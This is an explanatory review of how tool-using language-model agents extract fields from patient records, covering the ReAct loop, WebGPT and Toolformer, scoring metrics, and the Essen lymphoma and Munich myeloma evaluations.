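# The reliability of tool-using language-model agents for extracting data from patient records, and how to validate them

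## What does an agent do when it extracts data from a patient record?

Record extraction turns the contents of a patient record into values for defined fields, such as diagnosis date, tumour stage, or whether the patient has diabetes. Trained abstractors usually do this by hand. They read the record, apply the written definition of each field and type in the answer. Some hospitals and research groups now use language-model agents for this work. An agent here is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that chooses and makes tool calls over several steps until it returns an answer. A tool call is a request the model writes for outside software to carry out, such as a search, a database query or a calculation.

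### The record

An electronic patient record mixes coded entries with free text that a clinician typed or dictated. Coded entries come from fixed lists, so software can count and sort them. *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?*, a British study, gives an example of each. A family doctor's record may hold a code for codeine 60 mg tablets, while the free-text version reads "Px codeine 60 mg PO qid×7 days". Only the free text includes how often the patient should take the drug and for how long. According to the review *Extracting information from the text of electronic medical records*, clinicians write free text because the available codes can be too limiting and finding one may take longer than summarizing the visit in words.

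The coded entries and free-text notes in a patient record often contain different information. *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity* (Seinen, Kors and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for 1.8 million patients of Dutch family doctors. Only 13% of the medical concepts that software found in the notes had a similar coded entry, while 42% of the coded entries had a similar concept in the notes. The exact figures depend on how similar two concepts must be to count as a match, but an agent that queries only the coded entries will miss much of the information in the notes.

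Agents often reach both halves through FHIR, a standard for storing and exchanging health data. The major record vendors support it, according to *PhysicianBench* (2026). FHIR breaks a record into typed entries, such as laboratory results, prescriptions, diagnoses and documents, and links them to each other. In the data used in *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025), a prescription entry could hold a pointer to a second entry instead of the drug's name, so a program that read only the first entry could not identify the drug.

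Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined 104 million notes from one US health system and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier text about the same patient. Copying also spreads mistakes, and Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, found at least one error in the copied text of 86% of the 173 notes they checked, all by junior doctors in an intensive care unit. One note read "holding quetiapine" (a psychiatric drug), but the medication log showed that the patient was still getting it. An agent's answer will therefore depend on whether it reads the note or queries the log.

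In *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG*, Çinar-Koraş, Bauer and colleagues (2026) describe patient records at University Medicine Essen in Germany, where they run an extraction agent called ACIE. In a sample of 10,000 patients, the median patient had 52 documents after duplicates were removed, and one had 2,542. Software first has to convert scanned pages into text, and for the median patient about a tenth of the documents came out too poorly to use. The date attached to a document was the same day as the clinical date in its text at most 58.8% of the time.

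### The loop

ACIE and many similar agents follow a pattern that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *ReAct*, in which the model writes a piece of reasoning, makes a tool call, reads the result, and repeats. At step *t* the model has a context *c<sub>t</sub>*, which holds the question and everything that has happened so far, and it picks its next action from a set *A*. In the original experiments, the model could only search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string in it, or finish with an answer. *ReAct* enlarged the set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is all possible text. An action from *L* is called a "thought". It has no effect on the outside world and returns no result, but it is added to the context so that the next action can build on it.

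In this invented example, a patient has follicular lymphoma, a slow-growing cancer of the lymph system. The agent must find the date the disease first progressed for a study whose manual defines it as the date of the first scan that showed progression, provided a biopsy later confirmed it. The agent can search documents, open one in full, and query laboratory values.

| Step | Reasoning | Tool call | Result |
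|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The field needs the first scan that showed progression. Look for any mention of it. | Search all documents for "lymphoma progression" | Clinic letter, 4 March 2024: "progression 11/2023". PET-CT scan report, 12 September 2023: "enlarging nodes, suspicious for progression". Clinic letter, 2 May 2023: "stable partial remission, no progression". |
| 2 | The newest letter and the scan differ by two months. Read the letter in full. | Open the letter of 4 March 2024 | "Progression 11/2023. Second-line treatment since 6 November 2023." The letter mentions no scan from November. |
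| 3 | November may be the start of treatment. The definition also requires a biopsy. | Search pathology reports, September to November 2023 | Report of 22 September 2023: the lymph node sample of 20 September contains follicular lymphoma. |
| 4 | Scan and biopsy agree. Check whether blood values point to an earlier change. | Query lactate dehydrogenase (an enzyme that can rise as lymphoma grows), January to October 2023 | 201 U/L on 2 May, 214 on 10 July, 398 on 11 September. Normal is up to 250. |
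| 5 | Normal in July, high the day before the scan. Nothing points to an earlier date. | Return the answer | 12 September 2023, with the scan and pathology reports as sources |

A trajectory is the full sequence of reasoning, calls and results in one run. In this one, the agent reached a sensible answer but never looked specifically for other scans between May and September. Its first search could have missed a report that described "increasing lymphadenopathy" without using the word "progression".

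Working systems add planning, search and conflict rules to the loop. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built in Munich for patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The model drafts a plan with stopping conditions before it searches, then has up to eight rounds of tool use. If searches keep returning nothing, the software first doubles the number of results requested, then reduces the query to keywords, then removes the date limits. The system also has written rules for conflicting statements, including one that gives precedence to the most recent document. That rule is sensible for a list of current drugs, but it would have returned November for the invented patient if applied without further thought.

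### Four kinds of extraction

The easiest kind of extraction is looking up a stated value, such as Moll and colleagues' question about whether the patient has ever received a transplant of their own stem cells. Even a lookup can be hard, because the record may hold many possible sources for the answer. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot on three patients' records for a US heart-device registry, in which a model listed every source that might answer each question. Questions about medical history averaged 89 candidate sources per patient, and the model judged fewer than half of them usable.

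Choosing the right event among several is harder. The lymphoma date is one example. Another is the time a patient arrived at hospital, which may differ between the triage note, the ambulance handover and the nursing intake. The record contains all the candidate dates or times, but the agent has to work out which one the field refers to.

An agent may also have to build a timeline. One field in the Essen lymphoma study is a table of every line of therapy, transplant, operation and course of radiation, with dates and cycles. The agent has to find every row, leave out treatments that were planned but never given, and put the rest in order. The Essen team found that errors in event dates tended to come from picking the wrong event or wrongly leaving the field blank, while errors in tables tended to come from missing rows and guessed dates. There is therefore a case for treating event dates and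 timelines separately, although Moll and colleagues group them under "temporal reasoning".

The last kind is applying criteria to data from several documents. Under the revised staging system for myeloma, a patient is at stage I if the blood protein beta-2 microglobulin is below 3.5 mg/L, albumin is at least 3.5 g/dL, lactate dehydrogenase is normal and the cancer cells have none of three high-risk chromosome changes. The Munich question uses blood values from the previous 90 days and the chromosome result from the last available report. The correct stage may not be in the record, so the agent has to gather the inputs and pass them to a calculator.

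Ambiguity is a second source of difficulty in all four. Matheson and colleagues distinguish documentation ambiguity, where sources conflict, from clinical ambiguity, where the question allows several defensible interpretations. A patient's frailty, for example, would be hard to determine even from a chart with no conflicts.

### Other ways to put a record in front of a model

The simplest alternative to an agent is a single prompt, where someone pastes in a document with a question and the model answers once. This works if that person already knows which document holds the answer.

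Full-record reading removes that condition by putting the entire record in the prompt. The prompt in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) consists of all the patient's notes in chronological order, one question, and an instruction to answer in a short sentence. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and can take in only a limited number at once. Whether a record fits within that limit depends heavily on its format. In raw FHIR format, the average record in Lee and colleagues' benchmark was about 3 million tokens, too many for the models they considered. The Munich records were much more compact, and nine in ten were under roughly 245,000 tokens. In *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) argue against including the full record even when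 it fits, because the irrelevant text adds time and expense and is generally undesirable in a prompt.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches for relevant passages first and gives only those to the model. Single-pass RAG searches once, and the model answers from the results. The Essen team began this way, with filters for hospital stay, date and document category, but abandoned this approach because the labels the filters relied on were often missing or wrong. Single-pass RAG also fails when a question needs a second search that depends on the result of the first. Lee and colleagues asked whether a patient had a certain ultrasound procedure during the first hospital visit. A system limited to one call used it to find the visit, so it could not look up the linked procedures and answer the question.

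There is no sharp line between an agent and iterative RAG, which rewrites the query and searches again until it has enough information. Roughly, iterative RAG repeats that one operation, while an agent's model uses the last result to choose among several, such as opening a document, querying laboratory results or running a calculation.

### Where the values go

Some extracted data goes to registries. *CRISS* (2026), which describes a chatbot for cancer registrars, explains that hospitals report their cases to central registries, which produce the regional and national statistics used in research and health planning. One wrong tumour stage hardly changes a national figure, but the figure would change if the same agent made the same mistake in every hospital. Heart registries also supply data for quality reports, where one complication entered in error can count against a hospital with few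 cases.

In trial screening, staff check patients against a study's entry criteria. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Evidence Localization in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026) tests retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) for this task, using the criteria to guide the search. The trial may enrol someone its safety rules exclude if the agent misses an earlier treatment, and an eligible patient may never hear of the trial if the agent wrongly reports heart failure.

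If a study recorded the invented patient's date as 6 November instead of 12 September, it would add 55 days of apparent disease control. If the same kind of error affected many patients on one drug but not those on a competing drug, it could make the first drug appear to have a benefit it doesn't have.

People have the least time to notice an extraction error when the data is used for patient care. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) lists a missed medication and a misattributed laboratory value as errors that could mislead later decisions. A summary before surgery that leaves out a blood thinner could lead to serious bleeding. Roberts and colleagues point out that omissions are especially hard to catch because, unlike a false statement, a missing drug has no link to a note that the reader can check.

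### Counting right and wrong answers

To score an agent, a study needs a reference standard, which is the set of answers it treats as correct. In Munich, two oncologists answered each question independently, and a senior haematologist settled their disagreements. An existing registry is a weaker choice because it can contain errors. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) describes an agent that labels treatment outcomes, where most mismatches were errors in the data used to score it.

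Suppose a study checks progression dates for 100 patients, and the reference standard has a date for 40 of them.

| | Reference has a date | Reference has no date |
|---|---|---|
| Agent returns the right date | 30 | – |
| Agent returns a wrong date | 4 | 3 |
| Agent returns no date | 6 | 57 |

Precision is the share of returned values that are right, which here is 30 of 37, or 81%. Recall is the share of true values that the agent found, which is 30 of 40, or 75%. If a patient has a true date and the agent returns a wrong one, both measures fall. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 78% here. Lee and colleagues also apply precision and recall to the search, measuring what share of the fetched entries were relevant and what share of the relevant entries the agent fetched.

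The bottom row counts abstentions, cases in which the agent returned no value. The agent was correct to abstain in 57 of these 63 cases. An agent may abstain because the record does not contain the information or because it is unsure, and a blank alone does not show which. A blank also differs from a "no", and the Munich prompt distinguishes "not documented" from a documented negative finding.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two readers agree beyond what chance would produce. The formula is κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*), where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. If the columns of the table are one abstractor's answers and the rows are another's, they agree on whether a date exists for 34 + 57 = 91 of the 100 patients. One answers yes for 40% and the other for 37%, so the agreement expected by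 chance is 0.40 × 0.37 + 0.60 × 0.63 = 0.526, and κ is 0.81. Kappa can be much lower when most answers to a question are the same. On simple questions about a set of US records, Moll and colleagues' oncologists agreed 75% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34, because 72.5% of the answers were "no" and two readers would often have matched by chance.

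## What did ReAct, Toolformer and WebGPT show about accuracy?

The record agents in Essen and Munich follow a pattern developed in WebGPT, ReAct and Toolformer between 2021 and 2023. None of these systems was tested on patient records by its developers. WebGPT answered questions from Reddit, ReAct answered trivia questions and checked claims against Wikipedia, and Toolformer filled in missing facts and did short sums. The underlying models are several generations old, so the scores are out of date. The methods matter more because current agents still use them and share some of the weaknesses that the developers described.

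### Quotations that a person can check

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, click links, find text on a page, scroll, go back, or copy a passage as a quotation. At each step it received the question, the text at its current position and a short summary of its earlier actions, which was its only memory of them. When it stopped browsing or reached a limit (100 actions in the tests), it had to write an answer from the question and the quotations it had collected.

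The quotations were meant to help people judge the answers. Most questions came from a Reddit forum called "Explain Like I'm Five", and checking a free-form answer to such a question can require an expert, even with a search engine. Checking whether a quoted passage supports a claim is much easier. The labellers therefore did no research of their own. They counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge, and then chose the better of two answers. Even with this simpler task, two labellers agreed on the better answer only 73% of the time.

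The model first learned to imitate people by reproducing the commands they used to answer about 6,000 questions in the same browser. A second model, the reward model, then learned from about 16,000 comparisons between answers to predict which one a labeller would prefer. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r<sub>A</sub>* − *r<sub>B</sub>*)</sup>), so an answer that scores one point higher has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest score. Labellers preferred these answers to single answers from the imitation model 68% of the time.

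Labellers preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Ties counted as half, so WebGPT's answer won slightly more often than it lost. New labellers, who saw WebGPT's answers with the references removed, preferred them to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Both figures measure preference rather than accuracy, since both answers in a pair could be wrong.

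TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that people with common misconceptions tend to get wrong, comes closer to measuring accuracy. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, but both true and informative only 54% of the time. The figures differ because "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative. Record extraction has the same problem, since an agent that leaves every field blank never returns a wrong value.

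Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their training rewards a model for choosing passages that labellers find convincing, even if those passages are not a fair sample of the evidence, and they called references "far from a panacea". They also warned that citations make an answer look more authoritative, which could add to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In a test with 60 questions about conspiracy theories and misconceptions, questions worded as if the false belief were true seemed to draw inaccurate answers more often than neutral or sceptical ones. The test was too small to be conclusive, but extraction questions can have the same form, such as "When did the lymphoma progress?", which presupposes that it did.

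### Written reasoning between searches

ReAct's main results came from PaLM-540B, a large Google model, with no additional training. The model was given a prompt with a few worked examples in which a person had written out the thoughts, searches and results. It was tested on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and on FEVER, where it had to label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. A HotpotQA answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly. The search tool was deliberately weak and returned only the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page.

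| Method | HotpotQA (% exact match) | FEVER (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Reasoning only, majority of 21 answers | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Searches only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct (reasoning and searches) | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct first, majority vote as fallback | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote first, ReAct as fallback | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| Best system trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 |

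ReAct was more accurate than reasoning alone on FEVER, where a claim may differ from the truth only in a detail such as the year of a film. On HotpotQA it was slightly less accurate than both reasoning alone and answering directly. The best HotpotQA score came from running ReAct first and, if it had no answer after seven steps, taking the majority of 21 answers that the model had reasoned out without searching. This fallback would not work for patient records. PaLM, the model in these tests, had learned a lot about films and cities in training, but a model has not learned an individual patient's history that way, so an answer without a search would be a guess.

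Yao and colleagues examined 200 HotpotQA runs by hand to find out why answers were right or wrong. For each of two methods, they read 50 runs with a correct answer and 50 with a wrong one.

| | ReAct | Reasoning only |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers** | | |
| Sound reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Invented reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
| **Wrong answers** | | |
| Reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
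| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Invented reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Right, but did not match the reference exactly | 29% | 28% |

The drop from 56% to 0% is the best evidence in the three papers that looking things up reduces invention, but zero cases in a sample of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. ReAct's failures had other causes. Almost half were reasoning errors, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and calls. In almost a quarter, the search returned nothing useful and the model struggled to recover.

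The 6% of correct answers with invented support are three runs out of 50. In one of them, the question was which of two board games came out first, *San Marco* or *About Time*. The search for *San Marco* returned a district of Venice, and the search for *About Time* returned nothing. The model then wrote that *About Time* is a 2013 film, concluded that *San Marco* came first, and was marked correct. A record agent could likewise return the correct tumour stage after reading another patient's misfiled report, and an accuracy score would not reveal the mistake.

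Exact matching also understated the accuracy of both methods. For example, it counted "Israeli" as wrong because the reference answer was "Israel-American". If the hand-read runs are typical, giving credit for such answers would raise ReAct from 27.4% to about 48% and reasoning alone from 29.4% to about 49%. Counting only exact matches with sound support would give about 26% for ReAct and 25% for reasoning alone. Which method scores higher therefore depends on what counts as correct, and the differences are too small to rank them.

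### Learning when to make a call

WebGPT needed thousands of human demonstrations. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) wanted a model to learn tool use from only a handful of examples per tool. They used GPT-J, a small open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and gave it a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search and a question-answering system. The model produced its own training data from ordinary web text, such as a sentence saying that the Nile is about 6,853 kilometres long.

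1. The model picks places in the text where a call might help and writes candidate calls. Just before the number, it writes the question "What is the approximate length of the Nile?"
2. Software carries out the call, and the question-answering system returns 6,853 km.
3. The system measures how well the model predicts the text that follows. If *x<sub>j</sub>* are the tokens of the text and *z* is whatever the model sees in front of it, the loss from position *i* onwards is *L<sub>i</sub>*(*z*) = −Σ<sub>*j*≥*i*</sub> *w<sub>j−i</sub>* log *p*(*x<sub>j</sub>* | *z*, *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x<sub>j−1</sub>*). The weights *w* shrink to zero after five tokens, so only the next few words count. A low loss means a good prediction.
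4. The system compares two losses. *L*<sup>+</sup> is the loss when *z* contains the call and its result. *L*<sup>−</sup> is the lower of the loss with no call and the loss with the call but no result. The call stays only if *L*<sup>−</sup> − *L*<sup>+</sup> ≥ *τ<sub>f</sub>*, where *τ<sub>f</sub>* is a threshold that the researchers set for each tool.
5. The system inserts the surviving calls into the text and trains the model on it.

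*L*<sup>−</sup> includes the call without its result, so a call cannot pass just because its question makes the answer easier to predict. The Nile call scored 2.08. In a medical sentence about "85 patients (23%)", the model generated a call to divide 85 by 23. The result, 3.70, did not help predict the next number, and the call scored −0.02.

The inequality measures whether a result makes the existing text easier to predict, not whether it is true or relevant. A search for "fast train success" returned a passage about a pop single and still scored 0.92. Patient records would make this problem worse because they contain so much copied text. If a note wrongly states that a drug is on hold, a call that returns an earlier copy of the same mistake would score higher than one that returns the medication log.

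Toolformer did well on tasks that needed a single fact or a calculation. It correctly completed 53.5% of the statements in one set of facts, compared with 34.9% when its tool calls were disabled and 39.8% for GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger. On one set of arithmetic word problems, it scored 40.4% with tool calls and 14.8% without them. It did less well when it had to search, scoring 48.8% on the trivia set TriviaQA, compared with 65.9% for GPT-3 without tools.

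Schick and colleagues attribute this to a simple search engine and to the model's inability to rephrase a query or look through several results. They allowed at most one call per input. They also generated each training call independently, so the training data contained no examples in which the result of one call led to another. Toolformer therefore could not have made the four linked calls in the lymphoma example. Whether it made a call often depended on the exact wording of the input.

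### How much the examples mattered

Some of ReAct's most impressive results came from planning tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects, PaLM won 71% of games with the best ReAct prompts and 45% with the best prompts that left out the written reasoning. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) doubted that the reasoning caused the improvement. They ran the game with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of GPT-3.5, changing one part of the prompt at a time.

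When Verma and colleagues moved all the reasoning in the examples to the beginning, instead of spreading it between the actions, the three OpenAI models won more games. GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3% to 43.3%, while Claude 3 Opus's dropped slightly, from 56.6% to 50%. The choice of examples had a far larger effect. The original prompts always gave the model two worked examples of the type of task it then had to do. When both examples came from a different type of task in the same game, all four models' success rates fell to between 0% and 6.6%. They concluded that the models were largely imitating the examples.

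The evidence on the examples is strong. Their other claim, that the content of the reasoning hardly matters, has less support. When they replaced the reasoning with a stock phrase with no information about the task, the GPT models did about as well as before or better, but Claude 3 Opus fell from 56.6% to 30%. GPT-4 and Claude also played only 60 games per condition, so GPT-4's 13-point gain from the stock phrase comes to eight games.

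It is uncertain how far this applies to search, because Verma and colleagues tested only planning and left out HotpotQA and FEVER. An ALFWorld example contains nearly the whole solution, so a model can complete the task by copying it with different objects. A search, however, returns text that the examples could not have supplied. The critique therefore doesn't undermine ReAct's low rate of invented facts, but it is more relevant to how an agent searches. A prompt whose examples all deal with transplant dates may work badly for smoking history, and a team that tests only transplant dates would not find out.

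Verma and colleagues also counted how often the model followed a written thought with an action the game did not allow. This happened 40% of the time for the better GPT-3.5 version and 80% for the other, so a sensible plan did not guarantee a sensible next step, at least for those models.

### Tool use as a trained skill

Developers now train models to use tools instead of relying on examples in the prompt. Yao and colleagues had earlier found that a PaLM model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, beat every prompting method they tried on the 62-billion-parameter version. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes a later shift from training on expert demonstrations to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward.

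*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to a ReAct-style loop of reasoning and search. Training rewarded the model only if its final answer exactly matched the reference, and adjusted it only on the text it wrote, not the text it retrieved. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 43.3% on HotpotQA, against 27.4% for ReAct with a model almost 80 times larger. The comparison gives the newer method some advantage, since the small model had trained on HotpotQA questions and used a different search tool.

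A reward for the final answer alone would have given full credit to the lucky *San Marco* run. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the AI company MiniMax, describes a stricter rule for the search runs in its training data. A run with a correct answer counts only if the answer rests on evidence the model retrieved. The M2 models first learn from examples that alternate reasoning with tool calls, then go through reinforcement learning. Part of the reward is for finishing quickly, which saves time in office work but could in principle discourage an agent from looking for one more document in a patient's file. The agent in *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) trains on tasks closer to chart review, in which it compares evidence from several sources before writing a report.

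Access to a tool is not enough without such training. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), two Qwen3 models that had learned to reason at length in text were given a Python tool for competition mathematics. The smaller model made an average of 0.07 calls per attempt, and its accuracy fell from 54.3% to 50.3%. The larger one made almost no calls, and its accuracy fell from 66.0% to 58.0%. A hospital that connects a local model to its record system should therefore check the logs to see whether the model makes the calls at all.

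### From Wikipedia to patient records

Grounding, which means tying an answer to retrieved text, carries over well to record agents. If an agent has to return the passage behind each value, an abstractor can check it in seconds, although a supporting passage does not guarantee that the value is correct. A tool call alone is weaker evidence. *Tool-to-Self* (2026), which concerns models that crop and zoom into images, cites research in which the returned images often had little causal influence on the final answer. A team could test whether its record agent shares this problem by altering a date in a returned document and checking whether the agent's answer changes with it.

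The second is a sequence of steps that people can read. Yao and colleagues could sort failures into reasoning and search errors only because they could inspect the trajectories, and in one ALFWorld game a person made a failing run succeed by editing two of the agent's thoughts. The written reasoning also helps the model. MiniMax found that its models did worse when the software deleted their earlier reasoning between steps, especially in long searches. But developers can choose to drop readable reasoning. The agents in *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026) replace some of it with "continuous thoughts", which are internal number patterns that nobody can read as text. Their search queries and tool calls remain visible, so a hospital could still log what such an agent looked up, but it could not always tell why.

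The three early papers are much less informative about completeness. A HotpotQA question has one short answer, so the agent can stop as soon as it finds it. An agent compiling a table of every line of cancer treatment can't tell from the fourth row whether there should be a fifth. FEVER let the model answer that there was not enough information, which is a form of abstention, but ReAct reported only overall accuracy and not how often that answer was right.

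The three papers did not systematically test conflicting sources either. The nearest case was a question about the size of a hotel that had grown since the dataset was created. ReAct found the current figure, but the reference answer was out of date. The newer source was simply better there, unlike in the lymphoma example. WebGPT's labellers rated how trustworthy the sources were, but Nakano and colleagues trained the model only on which of two answers the labellers preferred overall.

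None of the three papers measured clinical harm, and their scoring methods could not have done so. Exact matching counts a misspelt hospital name and a missed blood thinner as one error each, even though the missed drug is more likely to harm the patient.

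## How accurate are agents on real patient records, and does the loop help?

In the two most detailed studies of agents on real hospital records, about 97% of answers were correct in Essen and 80% in Munich. The Essen study asked mostly for values stated in the records, and a physician accepted or rejected each answer. The Munich study asked harder questions and compared the answers with ones that experts had written beforehand, so the gap doesn't mean that one agent is much better than the other. A high score alone also doesn't show that the loop of reasoning and tool calls helps. Researchers have to test the same model on the same records without the loop to find out.

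### The Essen lymphoma registry

In June 2026, Çinar-Koraş and colleagues reported a test of their agent, ACIE, alongside a registry study of lymphoma patients. Two nuclear-medicine physicians and a haematologist had designed the study's data form before ACIE existed, so they could not have picked fields to suit it. ACIE filled in 74 fields for each of 99 patients, or 7,326 values in all. It used Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, an open model that runs on the hospital's own computers. One of two nuclear-medicine physicians checked each value against the cited passages and the hospital's clinical systems.

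The physicians accepted 96.5% of the values, but the pooled figure hides large differences between types of field.

| Field type | Values | Accepted | Accepted when the agent returned a value | Accepted when it left the field empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 4,455 | 98.6% | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Number | 891 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 98.4% |
| Yes or no | 792 | 98.6% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Free text | 297 | 96.0% | 93.3% | 97.8% |
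| Date | 594 | 84.3% | 91.8% | 69.8% |
| Table | 297 | 79.8% | 71.2% | 98.9% |
| All | 7,326 | 96.5% | 96.4% | 96.8% |

The agent almost always recognized when a table should stay empty, but the physicians rejected nearly three in ten of the tables it filled in. With dates, it was less reliable when it left a field empty than when it filled one in. Of the 202 date fields it left empty, 61 should have held a date. Counting those omissions, it found about 79% of the dates that existed.

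Three of the six date fields account for 77 of the 93 rejected dates. These fields are for the dates of progression, relapse and death, or for the date of the last follow-up or scan if the event never happened. The physicians accepted about 74% of the answers to them, compared with about 95% for the dates of diagnosis, latest biopsy and transformation (a change into a more aggressive lymphoma). The date of death or last follow-up had the fewest accepted answers, 55 of 99. An agent would get this date wrong if it looked for a death, found none and left the field blank. A better search would not fix that mistake, because the agent would have failed to apply the field's definition.

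The labels on the rejections understate how often the agent missed values. The physician chose one label for each of the 253 rejected values and used "missed extraction" for only nine (4%), but the agent had left 92 of the rejected fields (36%) empty. Most of those blanks must be among the 221 rejections labelled "incorrect value".

The physicians labelled no value as invented, and they found only one that the agent had entered in a field that should have stayed empty. That is a good result, but only one physician judged each value, with the agent's answer already in view, and the study did not measure how often physicians might disagree. The specialist who set up the fields had also refined the field definitions on some of the same patients. Çinar-Koraş and colleagues did not score single-pass RAG or any other simpler system on these fields, so we do not know how much the loop helped.

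### The Munich comparison

The Munich team tested its agent against simpler systems and published preliminary results in April 2026. The final version, *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026), appeared in October and added a comparison that changes the conclusion.

The hospital had treated 811 patients with multiple myeloma over 25 years, and their records held 44,962 documents and 1.3 million laboratory values. The team sampled 100 patients and asked five questions about each. Two were lookups, such as whether the patient had ever had sepsis. Two needed several documents or dates, such as the periods in which the patient received a certain drug. One required the agent to apply criteria, such as those for deciding whether the patient was eligible for a cell therapy.

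Two oncologists per patient answered the questions before any system ran. They agreed on 83% of the lookups, 75% of the questions about several documents or dates, and 61% of the criteria questions. The team dropped 31 of the 500 questions because the experts could not settle on an answer, which left 469. "Not documented" remained a possible answer, but dropping those questions removed some of the least clear cases, where an agent ought to say that it is unsure.

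The team compared the agent with single-pass RAG, iterative RAG and full-record reading, which filled the prompt with the patient's documents, newest first. The team's iterative RAG combined keyword search with search by meaning. All four systems used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that fits on a single graphics processor.

The agent also had a library of 42 written protocols, which the other systems lacked, and it selected about seven for each question. A protocol might explain how to reconstruct a course of treatment, or state that a treatment the patient received overrides an earlier plan. For the October version, the team gave the same protocols to iterative RAG.

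Each system answered every question ten times, and the scores below are averages. Single-value answers were scored as right or wrong, and lists were scored by F1, which gives partial credit.

| | Full record | Iterative RAG | Iterative RAG with protocols | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 469 questions | 75.8% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 80.1% |
| 90 criteria questions | 55.7% | 56.8% | 61.4% | 66.9% |
| Longest tenth of records (10 patients) | 61.8% | 65.1% | 66.6% | 76.9% |

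Single-pass RAG came last, at 71.5% overall. The agent beat full-record reading by 4.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of true differences that fit the data) of 1.9 to 6.8. The team calculated its confidence intervals by resampling whole patients instead of single questions, because answers about the same patient tend to be right or wrong together.

On lookup questions, the agent scored 86.5%, barely better than full-record reading at 85.0%, and iterative RAG with the protocols scored 88.0%. The agent's lead over full-record reading grew to 4.0 points on questions about several documents or dates and to 11.2 points on criteria questions.

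### Protocols or loop?

In the April version, Moll and colleagues reported 79.6% for the agent, 75.8% for full-record reading and 75.4% for iterative RAG, and concluded that only agentic reasoning could exceed the limit the other two had reached. The October comparison contradicts this. With the same protocols, iterative RAG came within 1.1 points of the agent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

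An ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system at a time, supports this. Without the protocols, which set out how haematologists read a record, the agent's score fell from 79.6% to 76.6%, about a point above ordinary iterative RAG. On criteria questions it fell from 65.1% to 53.3%, slightly below full-record reading. Removing the advance planning, the structured memory, the search filters or the staging calculators changed the overall score by at most 0.4 points. For most Munich patients, then, the protocols raised the score about three times as much as the loop did.

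The longest records were the exception, as the protocols added only 1.5 points to iterative RAG there, while the agent scored 10.3 points higher than iterative RAG with the same protocols (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 17.5). From the shortest records to the longest, the agent's score fell by 5.5 points and the score for full-record reading fell by 19.6. Moll and colleagues suggest that RAG has to evaluate all its evidence in one step, which works until there is too much evidence. This explanation is plausible, but the longest-record group had only ten patients and 47 questions, and the team calls the analysis exploratory.

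The choice of model also mattered. The team repeated the April comparison with four other open models. The table shows each model's best score without the agent, using either RAG or full-record reading.

| Model | Best without the agent | Agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 72.0% | 77.9% | +5.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.1% | 77.4% | +5.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.8% | 79.6% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 76.5% | 76.8% | +0.3 |
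| Gemma 4 31B | 82.4% | 81.6% | −0.8 |

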